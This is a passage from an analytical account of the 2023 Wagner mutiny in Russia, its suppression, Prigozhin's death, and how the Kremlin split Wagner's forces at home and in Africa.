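Putin spoke on television at 10 a.m. Moscow time (OODA Loop, *Vladimir Putin's Early Morning Address to the Russian People*, 2023). He did not name Prigozhin, but appealed to those who had been "lured into this criminal venture" by deceit or threats (translated in Meduza, *We're faced with a betrayal*, 2023). He thus offered a way out to the fighters but not to their leader. He called the revolt a stab in the back and compared it with 1917, when the Russian army fell apart in the middle of a war (The Spectator, 2023).

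By then a column was well north of Rostov on the M4, the motorway to Moscow. Footage that appeared online at about 10:30 shows soldiers at a checkpoint on the border of Voronezh region laying down their arms. A few hours later the column passed a point about 85 kilometres south of the city of Voronezh, while another group moved through a town to the south-east with two Pantsir air defence vehicles. Russian helicopters attacked Wagner forces on the road. Wagner shot down several helicopters and an Il-22M command aircraft, one of only 12 that Russia had.

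The lead vehicles entered Lipetsk region in the early afternoon. Officials there had excavators dig up the motorway and blocked other roads with trucks and school buses. Troops prepared a defensive line along the Oka, the river south of Moscow, and barricaded its bridges. Shortly before 6 p.m., a camera recorded Wagner vehicles at Krasnoye, about 330 kilometres from the capital. Later that evening, the office of Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, announced that he had negotiated a halt. Prigozhin confirmed in an audio message that his men were turning back and said they had come within 200 kilometres of Moscow. At about 11 p.m., Wagner began to leave Rostov, where residents cheered and shook Prigozhin's hand through the car window.

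Observers disagree about most of the numbers:

| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the whole mutiny | 8,000 (British intelligence) | 25,000 (Prigozhin) |
| Men driving on Moscow | 4,000 (Russian military bloggers) | 5,000 (a source close to the Donetsk leadership) |
| State aircraft lost | 7 (Kennan Institute) | 8 (Stepanenko and colleagues) |
| Dead among state forces | 13 (Stepanenko and colleagues) | 29 (Janes, a defence publisher) |
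| Closest approach to Moscow | 330 km (on film) | 200 km (Prigozhin) |

Prigozhin had strong reasons to exaggerate his numbers. Janes based its total on the crews needed to fly the lost aircraft, so 29 is better read as an upper limit than as a count. Some reports also placed Wagner fighters at Kashira, 95 kilometres from Moscow, but no footage has confirmed them. The usual figure of 200 kilometres may well be right, since nobody filmed the whole road.

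Bailey, Wolkov and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 25, 2023*, collected Russian claims that four columns had 350, 375, 100 and 212 vehicles and other pieces of equipment, or 1,037 in all. Most were unarmoured trucks, cars and buses, and the first column had nine tanks. A fast convoy under mobile air defence was much better suited to driving quickly up a motorway than to fighting in a city of some 13 million people.

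### What the security services knew

Western officials told The Wall Street Journal that the FSB had discovered the plot two days before Prigozhin meant to carry it out. They said he had planned to seize Shoigu and Gerasimov during a joint visit to a region bordering Ukraine, but moved early and improvised when the plan leaked. Viktor Zolotov, the head of Rosgvardia, also claimed that the authorities had known in advance and had expected the revolt between 22 and 25 June.

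If that is true, the unguarded headquarters in Rostov is hard to explain. Zolotov had a motive to claim foreknowledge, because his force had failed to engage the rebels and he would not have wanted to look surprised as well. But the Western account does not depend on his claim, and the warning signs were clear. The FSB had military counterintelligence officers inside Wagner. American agencies had seen the build-up near the border from outside the country and had firm evidence before 21 June that a revolt was imminent. American officials told The New York Times that Surovikin also knew beforehand.

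Meduza's sources suggest that the failure was higher up. Kremlin officials had discussed Prigozhin after he failed to escape the order. They considered him a daring opportunist who ignored the rules, but they saw no risk of an armed insurrection. When he announced the march, they thought he was bluffing to win concessions, and they changed their minds only when Rostov fell. One source thought the security services might not have dared to warn the president, because a warning would have forced someone to decide what to do about Prigozhin. Lukashenko said afterwards that he and Putin had "slept through" the situation and expected it to fizzle out.

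These accounts can all be true. Feaver's "fire alarms" work when a rival service gains by reporting misconduct, and the FSB disliked Wagner. But Prigozhin had insulted the defence minister for months without punishment, so an officer who reported him risked annoying a president who seemed to have chosen to tolerate him. Prigozhin also made so many threats that a real one was harder to recognise. In May, for example, he threatened to pull his men out of Bakhmut but did not revolt.

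### Why so few units resisted

Surprise explains Wagner's progress in the first hours. The army had most of its combat troops in Ukraine, and Stepanenko and colleagues concluded from the march that it lacked reserves in many rear areas. Conscripts with rifles at roadside checkpoints could do little against a column of tanks, and Russian commentators complained that the men called out to defend the country were mostly conscripts and Rosgvardia units.

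Many men also had no orders. Doxsee mentioned photographs and videos of police officers who stood by because nobody had told them to act. Borogan and Soldatov noted that, of the ministry's forces in the region, only air units were ordered to stop the columns. The air crews did attack, and they suffered heavy losses. This suggests that orders mattered more than private feelings about Prigozhin, at least among the men who received them.

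The evidence of sympathy for Wagner is weaker than it looks. People in Rostov brought the fighters food, and a senior American defence official said that many soldiers had deserted their commanders to join Wagner. Yet Stepanenko and colleagues found that Prigozhin had not won the defections he needed from the ministry's forces, and the only defectors he mentioned publicly were two men killed on his side. The soldiers who gave up their weapons at the Voronezh checkpoint may have liked Wagner, or they may have feared its firepower. Mankoff compared the Russian public with the Turks who stood in front of tanks during the attempted coup of 2016. Hardly any Russians defended Putin in that way or joined Prigozhin's march.

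Putin gave another explanation on 26 June, saying he had ordered steps to avoid large-scale bloodshed, according to DW's *Vladimir Putin* (2023). Zolotov likewise took credit for the defence of Moscow. With few troops available, gathering them behind a river made more sense than losing them piecemeal along 1,000 kilometres of motorway. But the rest of the day does not look like restraint. The air force attacked the column and bombed a bridge in Voronezh region, injuring three civilians. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing intelligence sources, that Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, had asked Kazakhstan for military help in case the army failed, and that its president refused. Patrushev would not have needed to ask if officials had been deliberately holding back a sufficient force.

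Finally, some officers may have been waiting to see who would win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who built his theory on coup attempts in Ghana, argues that soldiers in a coup are playing a coordination game. Most want above all to avoid a war inside the army and to avoid ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize a broadcasting station early because a confident announcement can persuade everyone else that resistance is already hopeless.

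An example with invented numbers shows how this can paralyse an army that would prefer to fight. An officer near the motorway gains 1 if he resists and the rest of the army does too, but loses 10 if he resists alone. If he stays in barracks and the others defeat the mutiny, he faces an inquiry and a ruined career, which counts as a loss of 4. If he stays and the others do not resist either, he loses nothing. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the others will resist. Resisting is worth p − 10(1 − p) and staying is worth −4p, so he resists only if p is greater than two-thirds. If every officer puts p at 60 per cent, none of them resists and the column drives past, although all of them would have gained by stopping it together.

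Borogan and Soldatov imagine the two generals in the Rostov courtyard wondering whether Prigozhin still had direct access to Putin, and whom Putin would blame if they used force and he then made a deal with Prigozhin. The army had bad memories of October 1993, when it shelled the Russian parliament on the president's orders. This account of the generals' thinking is guesswork, but Putin did make a deal that evening, so any officers who had worried about one were right to.

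Singh's account fits the night better than the day. Until 10 a.m. an officer could reasonably doubt which side Putin was on, and the state probably lost Rostov because officers waited and lacked orders. Then Putin went on television, called the revolt treason and ordered the army to put it down. Such a public signal should settle a coordination game, and governors and politicians did declare their loyalty. But the column drove on towards Moscow for about eight more hours without meeting a serious ground force. Some commanders may still have expected a deal, but by the afternoon the shortage of troops and the decision to defend the Oka better explain why the road was open.

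The forces that Putin kept as counterweights were no better at stopping Wagner than the regular army. Rosgvardia existed to deal with internal threats of this sort, yet Stepanenko and colleagues found no sign that any of its units had engaged Wagner. Kadyrov called the mutiny a knife in the back, and *Akhmat to the rescue* (Aleksandrov, 2023) described Kadyrov's force as the only military unit that declared itself ready to crush it. A Ukrainian officer reported that some Akhmat men had suddenly left the front at Marinka, perhaps to go to Rostov. One of their commanders later said his teams had come within 500 to 700 metres of Wagner's fighters, but they did not attack. Stepanenko and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because Kadyrov's first concern was to preserve his own force.

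Counterbalancing in general has this weakness, because the leader of an armed auxiliary owes his position to the men he would have to risk. He has good reason to declare his loyalty loudly but arrive late. On 27 June Putin assembled soldiers on a Kremlin square and thanked the army, Rosgvardia, the FSB and two other services. The Kremlin's *Address to Defence Ministry, National Guard, Federal Security Service, Interior Ministry* (2023) credits them all with ensuring law and order.

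### Mutiny or coup?

Borogan and Soldatov think Prigozhin only wanted better terms. They compare him to the *condottieri*, the mercenary captains of Renaissance Italy, who renegotiated with the prince in the middle of a battle because that was when he needed them most. Prigozhin gave a similar account on 26 June, saying he had marched to save Wagner from destruction and had not meant to overthrow the government. He did not attack Putin by name when he announced the march, and he let the military's work in Rostov continue. Stepanenko and colleagues suggest he held back to keep the threat of disrupting the war as leverage.

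ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 23, 2023* (2023) judged it most likely that Prigozhin meant to remove the defence ministry's leaders by force, probably by moving against the command in Rostov. It rejected the possibility that he was merely talking, because Wagner units were already moving. The assessment matches what he demanded in the courtyard and the kidnapping plan that anonymous Western officials described. According to Lukashenko, who had an interest in promoting his own role, Prigozhin was still asking for Shoigu and Gerasimov when he and Lukashenko spoke by telephone, and Lukashenko told him that nobody would hand them over.

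Prigozhin did none of the things that a man seizing power has to do. He named no government, and his men drove past the cities on the road to Moscow without trying to occupy them. Max Bergmann, who chaired the CSIS panel, observed that plotters normally go on television first to proclaim that they are in charge, and that Putin was the one who did so on 24 June. Those who suspected an attempt to take power could still point to the direction of the march, since a grievance against a ministry does not obviously require bringing tanks to the capital. Putin compared the revolt to 1917, and former president Dmitry Medvedev warned of Wagner getting hold of nuclear weapons. Meduza's editors wrote that morning of what appeared to be a developing armed coup.

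Prigozhin revolted because of the contract order, and the surest way to get rid of it was to remove the minister who had signed it. He seems to have hoped that Putin would do this. Stepanenko and colleagues suggest that he framed his complaints so that Putin could make scapegoats of Shoigu and Gerasimov for the failures in Ukraine. Mankoff also thinks the march was a show of force meant to push Putin into concessions.

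"Mutiny" is therefore the better word, and the Kremlin settled on it too. But even a mutiny threatened Putin. Had the plan worked, he would have kept his office, but an armed contractor would have chosen who ran his army. Even if Prigozhin wanted only a new contract, a panic in the capital or a few defecting regiments might have given him the chance to take much more, and nobody knows whether he would have turned it down.

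### Why the column turned back

Prigozhin said he stopped to avoid shedding Russian blood. His men had already killed at least 13 Russian airmen, so he must have meant Wagner's losses or much greater bloodshed. Bailey and colleagues, drawing on Meduza's reporting, give a less flattering account. Around midday Prigozhin tried to reach the presidential administration, but Putin refused to speak to him. He then saw that the army was not joining him and became less confident of success. The Kremlin began negotiating through Lukashenko, Putin's chief of staff Anton Vaino and the Russian ambassador to Belarus.

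Stepanenko and colleagues thought that Wagner could probably have reached the outskirts of Moscow. Bailey and colleagues thought that it would have struggled to occupy the city or to fight regular troops there for long. Both judgements fit what observers know of the column, since a force can move fast enough to reach a city and still be far too small to hold it. Lukashenko claims to have told Prigozhin that he would be crushed "like a bug" halfway to Moscow.

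Putin's speech had meanwhile removed Prigozhin's most plausible way of winning. If Prigozhin was trying to make Putin choose him over Shoigu, the march had failed by mid-morning, because Putin had publicly sided against him. Watling adds that the speech left Prigozhin's possible backers in the elite facing the prospect of a real fight, and none of them could predict which side the men in their intermingled organisations would take. Whoever moved first might bring down the government but not survive to replace it.

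There are also reports of blackmail. The Daily Telegraph reported that British intelligence had found that Russian agencies threatened to harm the families of Wagner's leaders. Olga Romanova, who runs a prisoners' rights group, said that the FSB had been threatening relatives of Wagner's convict recruits since the early hours of 24 June. The two reports support each other, and such threats would be in character for the Russian agencies. But the threats cannot be the main reason Prigozhin stopped, because by the evening he had enough other reasons and would probably have stopped anyway.

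To return to the invented numbers from before, a commander who set out with a 30 per cent chance of success and has no allies by nightfall might now put his chance at 5 per cent. Going on is then worth (0.05 × 100) − (0.95 × 10) = −4.5, so an offer that leaves him alive and free is better even if it is worth zero. Turning back fits a man trying to force a bargain better than one who had set out to take the Kremlin, to whom it should have looked like ruin. A blogger close to Wagner was furious that Prigozhin turned back and accused him of wrecking an effort that the group's fighters had prepared in advance.

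Under the deal, as Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov described it, prosecutors would drop the case against Prigozhin and he would go to Belarus. No fighter would face charges for the mutiny, and those who had taken no part could sign contracts with the Defence Ministry. Prigozhin thus lost the control of Wagner he had marched to keep. He also accepted the kind of promise that had worried him two weeks earlier, one Putin could break as soon as Wagner's men had left the motorway. Lukashenko acted as guarantor. He had dealt with Wagner before, having released 32 of its men after a quarrel with Moscow in 2020, and he says he talked Putin out of having Prigozhin killed. But he relied on Putin's support himself and could not punish Putin for breaking the promise. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, two months after he announced the march.

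## How the Kremlin broke up Wagner inside Russia

On the morning of 24 June 2023, Putin said that those behind the mutiny would not escape punishment, but by evening his officials had agreed to let them go. For two months, the state kept to the public terms of that deal while taking away most of the weapons and men that had given Prigozhin leverage.

### The settlement, June to August 2023

On 26 June Putin told Wagner's fighters that they could sign a contract with the Defence Ministry or another security agency, go home, or move to Belarus. This was more generous than the deal Peskov had described two days earlier, which promised contracts only to men who had taken no part in the mutiny. It also gave those who had marched a safe way to leave Prigozhin.

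The FSB closed its criminal case the next day, saying the participants had stopped their actions on 24 June. A month later the Carnegie Endowment noted that Wagner had gone unpunished although it had apparently killed several Russian pilots. In Feaver's model, this makes disobedience more attractive, because Russian commanders had just seen an armed agent escape prosecution after shooting down aircraft.

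On 29 June Putin met 35 people from Wagner, including Prigozhin and the commanders of its detachments, for almost three hours. The Kremlin disclosed the meeting only on 10 July. Putin then told a newspaper reporter that he had invited the commanders to go on serving together under Andrei Troshev, a senior Wagner officer. He said many of them nodded, but Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and could not see them, answered that the men did not agree. This account comes from Putin, who had a motive to show Prigozhin as out of touch with his own officers. The offer is easier to believe, because Troshev did go over to the Defence Ministry. He began assembling units of former Wagner men there, according to Focus' *Наследие Пригожина*, a Ukrainian account of what became of the group.

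On 12 July the ministry announced that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, over 2,500 tonnes of ammunition and about 20,000 small arms. The equipment included tanks, rocket launchers and Pantsir air defence vehicles like those that had travelled with the mutineers. These are the ministry's own figures, and it wanted the public to see a disarmed Wagner. If they are even roughly right, Prigozhin could no longer threaten another march to hold the Kremlin to its word.

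Several thousand fighters had meanwhile moved to a camp in Belarus. British defence intelligence estimated that 8,000 had gone and that 1,000 were still there in early 2024. Most did not stay long, as Marten explained in a memo for PONARS Eurasia a year after the mutiny. Belarus was already dismantling the camp by late August, and most of the men probably left once it was clear that Lukashenko would not pay them. Putin's budget figures imply pay of 144,000 roubles a month each, so 8,000 men would have cost Lukashenko more than a billion roubles a month.

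General Sergei Surovikin, the head of the air force, disappeared from public view after recording his appeal to the mutineers to stop. On 23 August Russian state media reported that he had lost his command. He reappeared in September and took a minor post coordinating air defence among former Soviet states. Vladimir Alekseyev, the GRU general who had sat with Prigozhin in the courtyard in Rostov, had also publicly told Wagner's fighters to stop, but he went on to lead a new corps of volunteer units. Surovikin reportedly knew of the plan in advance, which might explain why he fared worse, but the Kremlin has given no reason.

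### The crash of 23 August

While state media were still reporting Surovikin's removal, Prigozhin's business jet, an Embraer Legacy 600, crashed in the Tver region within half an hour of leaving an airfield near Moscow. All ten people on board died, including Prigozhin and Dmitry Utkin, Wagner's military commander. Russian investigators confirmed the victims' identities by genetic testing a few days later.

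American officials told reporters that week that, on a preliminary assessment, a deliberate explosion had brought the plane down, and that they saw no sign of a missile. SBS's *Putin orders Wagner fighters to sign oath of allegiance* reports that the Kremlin called Western suggestions that it ordered Prigozhin's death an "absolute lie". In October 2023 Putin said that investigators had found fragments of hand grenades in the bodies and that nothing had hit the plane from outside. He regretted that nobody had tested the dead for alcohol and drugs. In December The Wall Street Journal, citing Western intelligence officials and a former Russian one, reported that Nikolai Patrushev had organised the killing and that the bomb was under a wing.

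Putin and the American officials therefore agree that something exploded on the plane but disagree about who caused it. Brazil, where the plane's manufacturer is based, offered to help investigate under international rules, but Russia declined at the time. Focus overstates the evidence when it writes that Western services "confirmed" a Kremlin order, because no government has published proof of one. A state killing is still the most likely explanation, though this is an inference from the Russian state's motive, its means and its avoidance of an outside inquiry.

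Other commanders could conclude without proof that a bargain with Putin had protected Prigozhin for only two months. That belief should make them less willing to start a mutiny, but it gives a man who has already started one less reason to stop. In the invented numbers used earlier for the march on Moscow, continuing was worth −4.5 to the commander by nightfall, so he accepted an offer worth zero that left him alive. Had he expected the offer to end in his death, he would have valued it at −10, the same as defeat, and kept going. The dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model faces the same problem when he punishes plotters.

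### The oath and the new rules on armed units

Two days after the crash, Putin signed a decree requiring members of volunteer formations to swear an oath to the Russian flag. It also applies to territorial defence units and to groups that help carry out the armed forces' tasks, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Decree Forcing Paramilitary Fighters to Swear Oath* (2023). The men promise loyalty to Russia and strict obedience to their commanders. When asked about Wagner's future that day, Peskov said it did not legally exist. The decree could still cover Wagner's fighters, because it applies to individuals based on what they do, regardless of their employer's legal status.

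JURIST's *Putin orders members of Wagner Group to swear oath of allegiance* (2023) notes that many observers saw the oath and Prigozhin's death together as Putin reasserting control. But the oath alone adds little to his control, since the regular officers who waited to see what would happen on 24 June had all sworn one.

Changes to the rules on who may raise and arm a force mattered more. In the summer of 2023 Russia allowed its governors to set up armed regional companies. Lassila and Zavadskaya call these the governors' "own armies", but a governor cannot raise one independently. Rosgvardia oversees their creation, and Andrei Kartapolov, the head of the parliamentary defence committee, described them as state companies established by decision of the president. He said they would keep public order, and protect the borders during mobilisation, martial law or war. Their members would not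 be liable for damage they caused, and citizens would have no right to oppose their demands. According to the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT, 2023), which tracks Russian mobilisation, the oath decree also covers the staff of regional state enterprises that supply weapons to territorial defence forces. These are probably the same companies.

Rosgvardia gained most from the new rules. By the end of 2023 it had a legal "Volunteer Corps" and the right to use heavy weapons. Its chief, Viktor Zolotov, said in September 2025 that it had brought tanks, anti-tank guns, self-propelled artillery and rocket launchers into service for the first time. The Moscow Times' *Russia's National Guard Revives Tank Units, Chief Says* (2025) dates this reform to the mutiny. The Washington Times (2025) reported that British defence officials think Rosgvardia is ill suited to intense front-line fighting, which suggests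 that at least some of these weapons are meant for use inside Russia. Tanks give Rosgvardia the means to stop a column like Wagner's, but they do not make its commanders more willing to fight, and nobody found a Rosgvardia unit that had engaged Wagner in June 2023. Like Wagner, Rosgvardia is also outside the army, and its new weapons would make a mutiny of its own much more dangerous.

The state has not given up on armed companies either. In March 2026 Putin signed a law that lets security firms attached to energy companies and other strategic enterprises obtain military small arms, mainly to defend their sites against drones. These firms face much more paperwork than Wagner did to get its tanks. Each must apply to Rosgvardia and get clearance from the regional FSB, according to Dagens' *After the Wagner Group rebellion*, which relies on ISW's analysis.

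### Where the men went

In the autumn of 2023 all of Wagner's forces officially came under Rosgvardia's command, although its men abroad soon became part of the Defence Ministry's Africa Corps. Wagner announced the transfer to Rosgvardia on Telegram in October and said its "entire structure" would stay the same. British defence intelligence believed that three of its assault detachments joined the Volunteer Corps in late December. Their new base was in Rostov, next to a motor rifle division with tanks and artillery, whereas the old one at Molkino had been next to GRU special forces. Marten takes the move as a sign that they were preparing for conventional battle. Prigozhin's son Pavel also assembled a unit inside Rosgvardia with Wagner's former head of security.

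A smaller group went to Akhmat, the Chechen special forces of Prigozhin's former rival Kadyrov. The state news agency TASS reported in October 2023 that 170 Wagner men had joined. In April 2024 Kadyrov announced that 3,000 more would join under Aleksandr Kuznetsov, a veteran Wagner commander. Akhmat had a reputation for making videos rather than fighting, so experienced infantry could have strengthened it considerably.

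Other men joined Redut, a mercenary organisation older than Wagner with ties to military intelligence. It had grown into a network of more than 20 irregular formations in occupied Ukraine. War on the Rocks reports that some Wagner commanders moved to Redut after the mutiny. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, Zavadskaya and Lassila name Redut and a second company, Convoy, as Wagner's main replacements. Both companies take orders from the Defence Ministry.

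| Destination | Who controls it | Wagner men reported |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer Corps | Rosgvardia | three assault detachments |
| Akhmat special forces | Chechnya's part of Rosgvardia | 170, then 3,000 announced |
| Redut | Defence Ministry and GRU | some commanders |
| Convoy | Defence Ministry | no figure |

These transfers account for only a small part of a force that once had about 50,000 men. By Prigozhin's count, 20,000 had died, and many of the surviving convicts had earned their release and gone home. More than 20,000 men served under contracts with various private companies and then left, according to *Private military companies*, published by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). About 13,000 of the companies' former fighters reportedly received veteran status in 2024.

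Other fighters and families are still in court over payments. Kommersant's *Частная военная выплата* (2026) describes a claim for 15 million roubles by the widow of a convict from Kyrgyzstan who died in the battle for Bakhmut. Moscow courts rejected it because Wagner had an "uncertain legal status" and, in their view, the man had no connection to the Defence Ministry or the insurer Sogaz. In July 2026 Moscow's city court upheld a similar refusal to Nurlan Aitibekov, a disabled machine-gunner who holds the state's Order of Courage and sought more than 9 million roubles. Kommersant's *Мужество «музыканта» не оценили в суде* (2026) notes that other courts have accepted a medal as proof that a Wagner fighter was carrying out the army's tasks. Putin acknowledged the state's support for Wagner three days after the mutiny, when he wanted to portray the mutineers as ungrateful, saying that the budget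 had spent 110 billion roubles on insurance for these fighters. Now that the fighters and their families are asking for money, the state has fallen back on Wagner's lack of legal status.

### Why divide Wagner between rivals?

Putin divided Wagner among rival organisations. Marten counts three overseers, Rosgvardia, Akhmat and the GRU, and compares the arrangement to Putin's long habit of giving security agencies overlapping and competing tasks. A general concerned only with winning the war would probably have put all of Wagner under the GRU, which had worked with it from the start and has its own flexible special forces. Dividing it was a form of counterbalancing, since Zolotov, Kadyrov and the GRU's generals each control some of the veterans and have reason to report on one another. A new Prigozhin would have to win over men in several of these organisations before he could march.

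Putin may also have doubted the GRU after June 2023, since its close ties to Wagner had not prevented the mutiny. Zolotov is Putin's former bodyguard and answers to him directly.

Marten adds a simpler reason for choosing Rosgvardia, which is that it let Wagner's men avoid the Defence Ministry contracts that had set off the mutiny. They still come under the ministry's command in battle, so the change mainly affects who employs them and who watches them at home. If that was enough to make service acceptable, some of the resistance in June was to Shoigu personally and not to the state. In that case, the Kremlin might have avoided trouble with the fighters by offering Rosgvardia contracts from the start. The offer would have been less likely to satisfy Prigozhin, who would still have lost his army, but to Zolotov instead of Shoigu.

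Control of the companies that replaced Wagner is also divided. Prigozhin had recruited Wagner's men, handled its money and chosen its commanders. Zavadskaya and Lassila report that in the new companies, security services linked to oligarchs close to Putin manage the finances, while the ministry and the GRU direct operations. Businessmen still help to pay for volunteer units, but their money goes through the ministry, so a sponsor has less chance to make a commander dependent on him.

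Marten thinks neither of the likely reasons for using Rosgvardia has to do with fighting well, and she doubts Wagner can stay as adaptable under an agency with a narrower range of work. The Kremlin seems to have accepted a less useful force in return for a safer one.

### Did the Kremlin solve the problem?

Zavadskaya and Lassila argue that the Kremlin learned from its mistakes. They expect the new companies to be less potent than Wagner but unlikely to breed disloyalty. Horobets (2026), in *Kremlin Continues to Eliminate PMCs and Semi-Autonomous Volunteer Units*, goes further and thinks such forces are coming to an end in Russia. He says Redut and Convoy are now fully part of the Defence Ministry.

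Horobets's main evidence is the fate of Española, a company of football hooligans and far-right activists that its commander, Stanislav Orlov, founded in 2022. In October 2025 the company announced that it was disbanding and that its core personnel would transfer to state bodies. On 4 December security forces shot Orlov dead while trying to arrest him in occupied Sevastopol. Unlike Prigozhin, he had never openly confronted the Kremlin. Horobets concludes that even proven loyalty no longer protects a commander with his own following, symbols and media. That may be right, but nobody has shown who decided to close Española, and the police wanted Orlov for arms trafficking, a believable charge against the head of a militia.

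Zavadskaya and Lassila also give the opposing view in the same memo, writing that removing one autonomous actor leaves the system's weaknesses in place and "merely shifts them elsewhere". The two views are compatible because the mutiny involved two separate problems. A contractor had his own army, and the officials who should have stopped him waited for instructions. The Kremlin has dealt with the contractor, but none of its reforms reward officers for acting before they know what Putin wants, and Orlov's death is unlikely to encourage initiative.

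Spreading armed men among more organisations also creates risks. Lassila and Zavadskaya accept that competition between the groups makes a conspiracy harder, but they call the arrangement a possible "ticking time bomb" for the state's monopoly on violence. Marten worries about the succession. Zolotov and the Chechen commanders have good reason to stay loyal to Putin, but their organisations are largely his personal creations, and she doubts that anyone can predict whom they will follow once he is gone. Until then the divided system may work well. The absence of a second mutiny is weak evidence that it does, because nothing comparable to the first had happened in Russia for a century.

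### Akhmat, the force that signed

Kadyrov's forces are a better test than Wagner's remnants of whether state contracts make an armed auxiliary safe. Like Wagner, they are an auxiliary with a personal leader, but in June 2023 they signed the contracts that Prigozhin refused. If such contracts work, Kadyrov should have lost much of his control over them since then.

The human rights group Memorial estimated Kadyrov's forces at 16,000 to 18,000 in 2022 and at more than 33,000 in the spring of 2026, according to OC Media's *Kadyrov has 33,000 troops under personal command, report says*. The increase includes several regiments and battalions that formally belong to the Defence Ministry and have the weapons of regular army units. Memorial considers them loyal to Kadyrov first, because he placed his own commanders in charge. Their formal integration therefore let him extend his influence into the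 army.

Memorial makes an exception for the Akhmat special forces, the unit that took in the Wagner men. Their commander, Apti Alaudinov, received a senior post in the Defence Ministry in May 2024, and the unit no longer seems to answer to the Chechen leadership alone. Horobets sees this as part of a slow takeover. He adds that the fighters' pay, weapons and supplies come through the federal budget and the ministry, which limits what they can do without Moscow's approval. This point is less convincing, because Wagner also got its pay and shells from the state and still drove on Moscow. Giving Alaudinov a career outside Chechnya probably does more to loosen Kadyrov's hold, because Kadyrov could not replace that career if Alaudinov lost it.

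Alaudinov has also kept some of the freedom to speak out that Prigozhin had. In October 2024, five months after his appointment, he publicly criticised how the ministry, Rosgvardia and the border guards had responded to Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, according to OC Media's *Ukraine says it wiretapped Chechen Akhmat special forces headquarters*. He was still leading the unit in December 2026, by then as a lieutenant general, according to Lenta.ru's *Опубликовано обращение командира «Ахмата» об СВО* (2026).

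The Kremlin has been more patient with Kadyrov than with Prigozhin or Orlov, partly because he has been loyal and partly because removing him would be far more dangerous. Horobets expects Moscow to avoid drastic action for fear of instability in the North Caucasus. Kadyrov's rule over Chechnya also lets him control his fighters despite the contracts. According to Memorial, his regime fills its units partly by abducting men, threatening them with fabricated criminal cases and threatening their relatives.

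In October 2026 Kadyrov claimed to have sent more than 78,000 fighters to Ukraine, Caucasian Knot's *Озвучены новые данные о количестве отправленных на фронт бойцов из Чечни* reports. That figure may overstate the number of people sent, since such totals often count contracts and repeated deployments, according to Memorial. In April he had said that about 14,000 fighters were at the front.

Reports in May 2024 suggested that Kadyrov might be terminally ill, and in late December 2025 Russian and Ukrainian media reported a sharp decline in his health. He denied the later reports, but he has been promoting his sons. In autumn 2026 his 18-year-old son Adam presented the K-13 Team, an armed group made up largely of young relatives of senior Chechen officials. He posed for a photograph with 18 armed men, so the group may be little more than a publicity exercise. But The Insider's *Son of Chechen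 leader Ramzan Kadyrov puts together armed group* describes a related unit, based with an official Akhmat rapid-response force, that trains with drones and stops cars on Chechnya's roads. No Russian security agency has confirmed the K-13 Team as one of its own units.

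## How the Defence Ministry took over Wagner's work in Africa

Wagner's men in Africa took no part in the mutiny. Estimates of their number in early 2023 range from 3,500 to about 5,000, and most were in Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali. Notte (2025) points out in *Putin's New Frontier* that they were trained fighters under experienced commanders, unlike the convicts in Ukraine. In her memo for PONARS Eurasia, Marten suggested that their absence from the mutiny may help explain why the Kremlin let the group survive.

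Wagner's fighters in Africa were doing work that Moscow could not quickly give to anyone else. In the Central African Republic they guarded President Faustin-Archange Touadéra and fought alongside his army, and in Mali they fought for a military junta that had expelled French troops. *After Prigozhin* (Giustozzi and Lewis, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened to them. It draws on 22 interviews, nine of them with current or former Wagner staff. Most interviewees spoke off the record, and some had reason to disparage rival organisations. The paper reports that Russian officials never considered leaving Africa and wanted to shut down Wagner without losing the influence it had won.

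After the mutiny, the Russian authorities froze Wagner's accounts, and the Defence Ministry stopped its logistical support for Wagner in the Central African Republic. For two months Wagner could not pay salaries there. In Mali, soldiers at Sévaré airport saw Wagner's men spend the day of the mutiny on their phones and then stop operations for three or four days. Cutting off money is an ordinary way to punish a disobedient agent, but here it also hurt the governments that Moscow wanted to keep as clients.

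### The envoys and the Africa Corps

Prigozhin toured his African clients that summer to keep his contracts, while the ministry tried to take them over. It sent Yunus-bek Yevkurov, the deputy defence minister who had sat with Prigozhin in the Rostov courtyard, and General Andrei Averyanov, who ran the GRU's covert operations. On 22 August 2023, the day before Prigozhin's plane crashed, they told the Libyan warlord Khalifa Haftar that the ministry would now oversee Russia's engagement in his country. Over the following weeks Yevkurov also visited Syria, Burkina Faso and Niger.

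Averyanov reportedly told African leaders that GRU officers would now work on site and monitor Wagner. The FSB had had officers inside Wagner before the mutiny, so monitoring alone offered little protection against another mutiny. The Defence Ministry's prices probably mattered more. It began charging Wagner for weapons and transport, which it supplied free to companies that accepted its control, such as Redut. Wagner had to rent aircraft to reach Africa. Many of its men still disliked Redut because it paid less, imposed stricter discipline and reportedly discriminated against them.

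The ministry called its replacement the Africa Corps. Giustozzi and Lewis think this was mainly a recruitment brand, and that the real organisation was what their sources called the ministry's "PMC department", which Yevkurov headed by mid-2024. Its fighters sign contracts with the ministry, and the defence budget funds it. But it has a chain of command separate from the regular army's and is exempt from much of the ministry's usual bureaucracy. The ministry had therefore created its own armed auxiliary, hoping to keep Wagner's flexibility while paying the men and choosing their commanders itself.

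Internal sources date the decision to form this department to April or May 2023, before the mutiny. Some ministry sources claimed that Prigozhin was supposed to run it, which would mean he rebelled against a plan that included him. That claim is hard to reconcile with his public abuse of Shoigu in the same weeks, and ministry officials had an interest in making the mutiny look needless. However, a Wagner source also said that Prigozhin initially had some connection with the department.

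### Dividing Prigozhin's foreign companies

The state dissolved Prigozhin's media group without much trouble, because Russian agencies and broadcasters could take over its work. Some of his African employees moved to African Initiative, a news network that an FSB officer reportedly runs.

The mines and trading firms were harder to take over. In the Central African Republic, Wagner's fighters worked alongside Lobaye Invest, a company that managed gold mines, controlled diamond exports and ran a timber business. One source said that the ministry first sent Konstantin Mirzayants, the head of Redut, and Konstantin Pikalov of the company Convoy to take control of Prigozhin's businesses, and then sent the oligarch Arkady Rotenberg, but that all three failed. This account comes from one man, who called Prigozhin "our leader", but the ministry did struggle to understand how the firms in the Central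 African Republic fitted together. It kept on Dmitry Sytyi, one of Prigozhin's people there, to represent Russian economic interests.

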